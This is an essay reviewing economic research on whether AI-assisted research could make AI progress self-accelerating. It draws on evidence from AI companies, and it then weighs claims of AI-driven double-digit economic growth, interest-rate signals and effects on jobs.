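*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when such a loop would keep accelerating. It represents the process as a graph in which each point is a variable. An arrow runs from one variable to another that it affects, and is labelled with the elasticity of the second with respect to the first.

The graph starts with algorithmic efficiency, A, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By one measure, training a model to the level of GPT-2 took 700 times less compute in 2026 than in 2019. One arrow runs directly from A to dA/dt, the rate at which researchers improve A, because past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so steady progress there has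 required more and more researchers.

In a second path, better algorithms raise AI capability, C, and more capable AI finds more improvements. The strength of this path is the product of its elasticities, because each link acts on the percentage change from the previous link. If a 1 percent gain in A raises C by 2 percent, and each 1 percent gain in C raises dA/dt by 0.2 percent, then the original gain raises dA/dt by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 percent. A low elasticity at any link weakens the whole path, and if any elasticity is zero, the path has no effect.

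Adding the two paths gives the total elasticity:

total = (direct effect of A on dA/dt) + (effect of A on C) × (effect of C on dA/dt)

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate of A is dA/dt divided by A. When algorithms are 10 percent better, researchers have to find improvements 10 percent faster to keep the growth rate the same. If the total elasticity is below 1, growth slows. If it is above 1, growth speeds up even with the same number of people and chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

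For example, if the direct effect is 0.4, the total with the numbers above is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. If AI is twice as useful for research, so that the last link is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the total is 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. Suppose both cases start at a growth rate that would triple A in a year if that rate stayed constant.

| Total elasticity | First tenfold gain | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 32 months | 51 months | 80 months |
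| 1.0 | 25 months | 25 months | 25 months |
| 1.2 | 20 months | 13 months | 8 months |

In the bottom row, A becomes infinite after about four and a half years. This can't happen in reality, so the elasticity must fall at some point, but the calculation doesn't show when.

Even in the top row, AI may be making research much faster than it would otherwise be, and companies can prevent the slowdown by continuing to add researchers and chips. Complete automation doesn't guarantee the outcome in the bottom row, because a company could replace every human researcher with AI and still have a total elasticity below 1. Good left out this possibility when he wrote "unquestionably".

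### Is the loop strong enough now?

To compare the threshold with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and it already accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, measures capability. A regression of index scores on compute gives about 6.5 for the last factor, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points. The condition is then met if one more index point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

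One point is the difference between Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. To meet the condition, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive.

The actual gain appears to be smaller. Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025 with a model that scored 16 points below Opus 4.8. At the time, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is about 9 percent per point. The strength of the loop is therefore about 0.09 × 6.5, or a little under 0.6. For it to reach 1, research productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold.

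The data behind this comparison are very weak. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence on how capability affects research effort, and they think the fourfold gain, which staff estimated for themselves, is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would mean only 4 percent per point. The amount of code is also an indirect measure of productivity. Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, infers from this that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

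The threshold could also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, already below the 9 percent estimate. If research effort had instead grown fivefold a year, the threshold would be about 23 percent. Effort has probably grown faster lately, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had risen a hundredfold in six months.

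Nine percent is also an average over a period when the return was rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent return would be 17 percent, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining but could soon become so.

They also describe how to use company accounts to estimate the return. A company that spends its research budget efficiently will spend on each input in proportion to what a little more of it contributes. The effect of capability on research effort then equals the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a measure of how far a better model can substitute for more copies of a worse one. Older estimates put that measure between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, a company would have to spend half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach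 the 15 percent threshold. No company has published the share of its research budget that it spends this way.

### Researchers and compute

The calibration applies to AI's present contribution. As AI labour becomes abundant, whether the loop stays strong depends on how well researchers, human or AI, can substitute for the compute used in experiments. Experiments use a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs.

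In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined past progress in software. Their estimates imply that better algorithms alone don't push the total elasticity above 1, so an explosion would also need AI to contribute labour to the research that improves it. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu asked whether a shortage of compute would then stop the explosion. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, σ, from how AI companies' use of each varied with their relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues judge the results inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. If they do, a fixed stock of chips will run fewer and fewer useful experiments.

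A simple calculation shows why the answer is hard to extract from experience so far. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

This is the case where σ equals 1. Keeping the same weights, changing σ and leaving compute constant gives these rates of progress:

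| σ | Four times the research labour | A hundred times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 2.1 times | 13 times |
| 2 | 2.4 times | 35 times |

Evidence from a company whose researchers have become four times as productive would barely distinguish the three rows. But with a hundred times as much labour, the top row is close to its ceiling, while the bottom row is still rising. An optimist and a pessimist about compute bottlenecks can therefore agree on everything observed so far. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

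Bottlenecks inside the algorithms can also limit progress. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total compute to 55 percent of the original, and making it a hundred times as efficient cuts it to 50.5 percent. Overall efficiency can't double unless the other process also improves. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts limited in this way, with AI helping most with work that is easy to check, such as making models run faster.

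Some algorithms help only at large scale. If that is generally true and a company's training compute stays fixed, better algorithms will eventually stop making its models more capable.

Data may matter even more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the public methods and public data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for better model designs. Their largest runs were tiny by industry standards and covered only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Still, if much "algorithmic" progress is really better data, an AI that improves only the algorithms would speed up AI progress less than it seems. AI can help produce data too, particularly practice problems for later training, so this limit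 may also ease.

### Narrow and broad capability

The loop needs AI that is good at AI research, but that AI may not be good at much else. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capability, which improves algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into the loop. Suppose the loop gives algorithms a total elasticity of 1.2, but each 1 percent gain in algorithms shrinks the effect of further gains on broad capability by 0.3 percent. The total for broad capability is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so algorithms accelerate while broad capability does not.

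This split is plausible because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best where a computer can check the answer. METR tested AI models on research tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of capability accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, which gives a model no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, did not accelerate. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for these conditions.

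But judgement is improving too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude models released in 2025 made better research decisions than people half the time, and a model from April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. A narrow system could also discover a method that makes models better at everything, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

### Revenue that buys more chips

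A forecaster who corrects Good's argument by holding compute and data constant can make the opposite mistake. More capable AI earns more revenue and attracts more investment, which pays for more chips and data, and these make the next model more capable. Holding compute fixed is right for asking whether software alone could sustain acceleration, but a forecast that does so leaves out this feedback.

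Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their model. The research loop then no longer has to reach 1 alone, because the condition adds the loops together:

research loop + (revenue → training compute and data) + (revenue → research compute) > 1

The calibration put the research loop at a little under 0.6. In the model, training compute has the same effect on capability as algorithmic efficiency, 6.5 index points for each unit of growth. If each further point of capability raised the budget for chips by y, then counting only the loop through training compute, the condition would be

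0.56 + 6.5 × y > 1

This holds when y is above about 7 percent. Over the 16 points between the two Claude models, that would mean the budget roughly triples. AI companies' revenue has grown roughly threefold a year, and Anthropic took more than a year to gain those 16 points. On these numbers, a company that looked well short of self-sustaining acceleration with fixed compute could be past the threshold once it spends its revenue on chips.

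That result also depends on partial-equilibrium reasoning. It assumes that all revenue growth comes from greater capability, and that a company can buy more chips without raising their price. The second assumption is reasonable for one small buyer, but not when the largest developers expand together and chip factories can't keep up. If half of each budget increase went into higher chip prices, y would have to be about 13 percent. The economic loop is also slower than the research loop, because software can spread through a company in days while new factories take years. Cunningham and colleagues left the economic loop out of their calibration partly for that reason, and have not yet estimated its strength.

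### Evidence from Anthropic

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a METR team spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining research at Anthropic. The team reviewed data on unreleased models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

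Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, the estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. The result still surprised some specialists. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

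Tadepalli argues that the 80 percent figure leaves out Anthropic's strong incentive to give researchers more compute for experiments when AI makes them more productive. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour productivity raises the rate of progress by 46 percent if compute stays constant, but by 100 percent if compute also doubles. Counting the extra compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

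The right way to count depends on the question. If Anthropic bought the compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, the whole 100 percent is an effect of better AI, and a forecaster should use that total. Someone estimating the effect of a limit on research compute needs Tadepalli's division, because the limit would remove the second part and leave the first.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared and coding agents were still too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's models showed a similar acceleration in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later. That would fit with METR getting a lower figure when it included other companies. It would also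 mean that Cotra's extrapolation compounds a speed-up that happens only once.

A doubling of the pace of AI progress does not show that the loop is self-sustaining, even if AI caused the whole increase. With a total elasticity of 0.8, a new research tool can double the rate of progress, but progress then gradually slows again. A pace that kept rising while labour, chips and data did not would be evidence for a total elasticity above 1.

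### Evidence from Google DeepMind and OpenAI

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. AI is automating some parts of the work, but people remain involved. This is consistent with a bottleneck, in which AI does some steps much faster but people and experiments set the overall pace.

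The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), however, reports that in late November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress. The two statements may not conflict, because the article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help can matter a great deal without producing self-sustaining acceleration. Kavukcuoglu's remark is also much weaker evidence than a measured trend, though the situation may have changed since the report.

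OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026) published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had measured on a sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Based on standard scaling laws, Cotra and Denain would have expected the decline to slow.

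AI systems doing research could have caused the break, but so could ordinary delays. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Much of the steep fall could therefore come from a backlog of human work reaching the models at the same time, along with more compute. The measurement may also be at fault. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact and that OpenAI acknowledges its test sample is small, though the blog doubts Ord's explanation.

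Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. It also seems possible for loss to change without a matching change in capability. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted in December that two capability indices show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. If lower loss now adds less to capability than it used to, the link from algorithms to capability has weakened, and faster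 progress in pretraining would strengthen the research loop by less than the sevenfold figure suggests.

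## From AI capability to economic growth

Many people at AI companies expect rapid progress in AI to bring double-digit economic growth. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) gives several examples. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote of 30 percent or more in his essay *Situational Awareness*, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to expect economies to double in the 2030s. The US economy currently grows by about 2 percent a year.

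When something becomes abundant, its price falls, and people spend more of their money on whatever is still scarce. The usual argument that output must rise enormously if AI can do most tasks cheaply leaves this out, because it treats the value of each task as fixed.

### Hulten's theorem

Total factor productivity (TFP) is an economy's output per unit of labour and capital combined. In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved that when an activity becomes slightly cheaper, TFP rises by the activity's share of the economy's costs multiplied by the percentage cost saving. For example, if road haulage makes up 2 percent of all costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2 percent.

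The theorem assumes that competitive markets already put labour and capital where they are worth most. If they do, moving a few workers after a small improvement adds almost nothing, so a forecaster can ignore it.

In 2024, Acemoglu applied this formula to AI, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied it with different inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two applications.

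| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value added | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years (the product) | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The two estimates differ by at most a factor of three on any input, but the differences multiply, so one result is ten times the other. Both estimates predate coding agents, which have probably raised the share of tasks worth automating.

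The formula breaks down for very large changes. If AI did all work at no cost, the first three inputs would be 100 percent, and the formula would give a gain of 57 percent using Aghion and Bunel's labour share. But machines in that economy could build more machines without workers, and output could keep growing for as long as they did.

### Two tasks, one of them free

The main reason for the failure is that cost shares change. Take again an economy with two equally weighted tasks, X and Z, and an elasticity of substitution σ of 0.5. Output is then

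Y = 2XZ / (X + Z)

Half the workers do each task, and X, Z and Y all start at 1. Now suppose AI makes work on X more productive.

| Productivity at X | Forecast if X's cost share stayed at half | Output if workers stay put | Output if workers move | X's cost share after they move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 41% |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 24% |
| 100 times | 10 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 9% |
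| Unlimited (X is free) | unlimited | 2 | 4 | 0% |

Assuming a fixed cost share for X gives a nearly correct forecast if X improves twofold, but one that is three times too high if X improves a hundredfold, because X becomes so cheap that improving it further saves very little. If σ were above 1, X's share would rise instead, and the forecast would be too low.

When X becomes free, output is 2Z. If the workers who used to do X stay idle, Z remains 1 and output doubles. If they all move to Z, Z doubles too and output quadruples. A forecaster who holds the allocation of workers fixed finds the bottleneck but misses half of the output that the economy could reach. However, moving takes time, since an unemployed programmer cannot become a nurse in a month, and the fourfold increase assumes that people who did X are just as good at Z.

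### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

The economist William Baumol described the same shift in cost shares in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago, but their wages have risen, because otherwise they would leave for industries where productivity has grown. Live music has therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Baumol's cost disease is the tendency of activities with slow productivity growth to become relatively expensive and take up a larger share of spending. As that share rises, the growth of the whole economy falls towards the slower rate of these activities.

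Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Computing is a suggestive precedent. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's estimate that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. US growth stayed near 2 percent a year over that period.

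Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call bottleneck tasks weak links. They work out what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP. If nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by 2 percent. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, it would raise output by less than 1 percent. They then suppose that AI takes over all cognitive work, which they put at half of labour income, or a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, output rises by only about 19 percent.

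The condition "if nothing else changed" matters a great deal because it leaves the displaced workers idle. If they all moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be about 48 percent, assuming a third of GDP goes to those tasks and a third to capital. That is still small for an economy with unlimited free cognitive work, but it is two and a half times the gain under a fixed allocation.

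Jones and Tonetti's estimates for the past make automation look more powerful. Machines have improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people, so automating more tasks lets more of the economy improve at the faster rate. If US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their TFP growth up to 2023.

The weakest part of this history is the estimate of how many tasks were automated each year, which Jones and Tonetti got by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research. They call the measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

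### Evidence from software

Software developers have used AI more intensively than almost anyone, so weak links should be visible in their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched the output of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub to records of their AI use. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, the batches of changes that developers save to a project, by 40 percent. The cumulative gain was 140 percent with interactive coding agents and 180 percent with autonomous agents.

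The gains were smaller at later stages of development. MIT Sloan reports that the 180 percent increase in coding activity led to 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases. More new apps reached the app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. If we use that elasticity in the equally weighted formula and hold human effort fixed, multiplying the AI-assisted input by 2.8 would raise output by 24 percent, and no increase in that input could raise output by more than 26 percent. The equal weights are arbitrary, but the 24 percent figure is close to the 30 percent rise in releases.

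An elasticity estimated from these tools may not last, because it describes teams in which people still decide what to build, review the code and approve the release. If AI takes over the reviewing as well, human review is no longer a bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti make a similar point about their own model, in which capital and labour substitute for each other more easily once firms can automate more tasks.

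Better reviewing would not solve the problem of flat downloads. People have limited time for apps, so a developer who releases more may mostly take users from other developers.

### When growth explodes

Weak links limit output only while some tasks still need people. Jones and Tonetti distinguish three possible futures.

In one scenario, machines never learn to do some tasks, say 5 percent of them. Perfecting the other 95 percent would multiply output by 20^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.3, output would rise by a factor of 3.6. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks.

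This limit is on the level of output, so the economy could still grow very fast as it approached the limit. If the 3.6-fold gain took thirty years, it would add about 4.4 percent a year. With σ at 0.5, the gain would be twentyfold, adding more than 10 percent a year over the same period. Growth could therefore stay in double digits for a generation even though people remained essential.

In another future, machines take over every task within a finite time. Labour then no longer limits production, and output is proportional to capital:

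Y = B × K

where K is the stock of capital and B is its productivity. If people invest a share i of output and a fraction δ of capital wears out each year, then

growth rate of K = i × B − δ

Suppose the share of output invested, i, is 20 percent, annual depreciation, δ, is 5 percent, and each unit of capital produces a third of a unit of output a year, B. Capital then grows by only 1.7 percent a year, even though machines do all the work. Doubling B raises the rate to 8.3 percent, and doubling it again raises the rate to 21.7 percent. Full automation removes the ceiling on output, but growth explodes only if machines keep getting better at producing more machines. Anything that machines cannot make, such as land, would also have to be unimportant or replaceable.

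In the intermediate case, the share of tasks that need people approaches zero but never reaches it. Jones and Tonetti constructed examples of this case, some with explosive growth and some without.

They also simulated the coming decades, with better ideas leading to more automation and more automation leading to better ideas. When they fitted the model to the private business sector since 1950, growth reached only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. When they fitted it to the computer industry, as though AI made the whole economy improve like computers, growth accelerated until income became infinite around 2060. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will accelerate substantially only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links.

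### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas consider economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that this is not a forecast. They don't dispute that AI's capabilities are exploding, or that growth theory allows the economy to double every year.

One recommendation is to ask how much richer people will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. Doubling income in that time requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, more than twice the recent US rate. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

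According to Moll and Imas, double-digit growth requires all of these to hold:

- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People continue to spend heavily on what AI has automated.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
- AI automates research and development, and technology advances explosively.

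The requirement about spending restates Baumol's argument. People may want a human teacher or therapist even if a machine is as good, and richer people may bid up house prices in places where nobody can build more. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) criticizes economic studies of AI for concentrating on higher productivity and rarely examining what the extra productivity will be for. It also reports that the spread of broadband added about one percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s, which is a useful comparison for the size of the claims about AI.

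Even if automated research let AI companies improve their systems faster and faster, it would not necessarily speed up every other industry. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarises work by Benjamin Jones, who finds that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit innovation even with unlimited machine intelligence. For example, even a very intelligent designer of a drug trial would have to wait for patients to respond.

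A list of necessary conditions can make an outcome look less likely than it is. The five conditions are not independent, since explosive research would also speed up automation and lower the price of machines. If each had a 70 percent chance, multiplying the chances would give 17 percent for all five. That calculation holds everything else fixed, which is the same kind of mistake that Moll and Imas find in other people's forecasts.

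A short burst of growth may not require automated research. Moll and Imas themselves describe a textbook model in which replacing labour with capital removes the labour bottleneck and causes a temporary growth explosion.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records that Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against explosive growth, while the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on it. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. At those odds, the bet breaks even if the probability of such growth is 20 percent.

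The bet doesn't test the 10 percent threshold, because Moll would win even if growth reached 12 percent. It also depends on official GDP. Agrawal and colleagues describe a paper by Diane Coyle and John Poquiz, who argue that GDP misses free digital goods and improvements in personalised services. The fast-growth side could therefore lose even if living standards rose by more than 15 percent.

### The case for faster growth

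The disagreement depends heavily on σ. Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy uses a substitution parameter of −0.65, equivalent to a σ of about 0.6. At that value, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives an 87 percent gain from infinitely productive cognitive work, instead of 19 percent, even before any workers move. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* accordingly finds that growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Nobody has measured σ for changes of this size. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, but it is for substitution between capital and labour as a whole.

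Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces most of the divide to weak links. But people who accept weak links can still disagree about when machines will replace them. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor reports that growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, but expects automation to come earlier and so predicts at least 30 percent by then. Anton Korinek, who now leads economic research at Anthropic, thinks fully automated AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years (Cole 2026, *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*). Yet in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, growth reaches 15 percent by 2030 only in the most extreme of three scenarios.

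History offers some support for faster growth. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and explosive growth, Tamay Besiroglu points out that growth accelerated greatly with the industrial revolution and probably with the invention of farming. Countries catching up with richer ones have also often grown by more than 10 percent a year, so economies can build factories and retrain workers at that pace. But those countries could copy existing technologies, while a leading economy would have to invent new ones, so the case for explosive growth relies heavily on automated research.

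These arguments have changed few minds. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups remained far apart even when they had incentives to find common ground, and suggests they start from different beliefs about how the world works.

### Saving and interest rates

Expectations of rapid growth push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and companies that expect high returns want to borrow more. Growth forecasts often omit this effect and assume that companies can finance the machines needed for that growth at today's interest rates.

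A standard formula for this is

r = ρ + θ × g

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is expected growth in consumption and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they become richer. With θ at 2, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 10 percent would raise real rates by 16 percentage points. Uncertainty about the future works in the opposite direction, because it encourages people to save as a precaution.

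If growth leads people to save less, the lower saving can slow that growth. In the fully automated economy above, capital grew by 21.7 percent a year when people invested a fifth of output. If they invested a tenth, it would grow by 8.3 percent a year. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) describes a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which annual growth is 11.7 or 2.2 percent, depending on how saving responds.

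A mild version of this offset is already happening. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that new data centres have raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the stock market boom that came with them. Much of the equipment comes from abroad, so buying it adds little to US output. The economy was also already near full employment, so the extra demand pushed up interest rates, which discourages other investment such as housing. The estimate excludes any productivity gains from AI.

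### What bond markets have shown

If investors expected explosive growth, long-term real interest rates should be very high. They have risen, but by far less than the formula implies. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* that many estimates of the natural rate (the real short-term rate after temporary shocks have passed) rose by about 1 percentage point after 2020. With θ at 2, that rise corresponds to half a percentage point of extra growth. It could also reflect a 6 percent chance that growth rises from 2 to 10 percent, if we ignore the effect of uncertainty on interest rates.

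Even this rise may have little to do with AI. A Reuters column argues that bond markets may be adjusting to AI investment and higher productivity, but Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows real yields jumping after the US tariff announcements and the start of the war with Iran. Christensen and Rudebusch found that the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points during the three-day windows around major AI releases, so AI news does not explain the increase.

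*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found an effect in the same direction in a more detailed test, which examined US government bond yields around 30 model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

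In the simplest model, this means that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases, that would add up to 1.5 points, most of the normal growth in US income per person, unless other news offset it. Investors are unlikely to have become so pessimistic while they were bidding up the shares of AI companies. The yields could instead have fallen because investors came to see human extinction or unlimited abundance as less likely, and so had more reason to save. Either outcome would make saving pointless.

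The simplest model also treats all investors as one person. Andrews and Farboodi discuss explanations that drop this assumption. If the gains from AI go mainly to wealthy shareholders, who save much of their income, those shareholders may buy more bonds and push yields down even though total growth speeds up. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. This is consistent with investors expecting open models to spread the gains more widely, though other explanations are possible.

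Another explanation is that faster growth would bring in more tax and make government debt safer, and investors accept a lower yield on safer debt. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* argues that falling yields could therefore be the expected result of investors becoming slightly more optimistic about growth.

Companies' spending implies much higher expectations. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) starts from the capital investment of five large firms, which it puts at $155 billion in 2022 and a forecast $755 billion in 2026. In its model, such spending is justified only if there is a chance of rare booms that each multiply the AI sector's productivity by about 2.7. These firms and their shareholders would collect much of the profit from a boom, so they can rationally invest heavily even if they think one is unlikely.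 *What's not to like about rising bond yields?* (Kirchner) suggests that the modest rise in yields may reflect reasonable doubts about how fast and how far AI will spread.

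## Automation, wages and employment

Forecasts about jobs often start, like forecasts about growth, from an estimate of what AI can do. A common inference is that if AI can do 30 percent of the tasks in an economy, about 30 percent of its jobs will disappear. This holds at least five things fixed:

- Product prices. When AI makes it cheaper to review a contract, competition between law firms lowers what clients pay.
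- Demand. At the lower price, clients order more reviews and spend some of their savings on other things.
- The list of tasks. New technology creates work that nobody did before, such as checking what an AI agent has done.
- Workers' occupations. People who lose one kind of work look for another.
- The supply of capital. Machines do the automated work, and somebody has to build and finance them.

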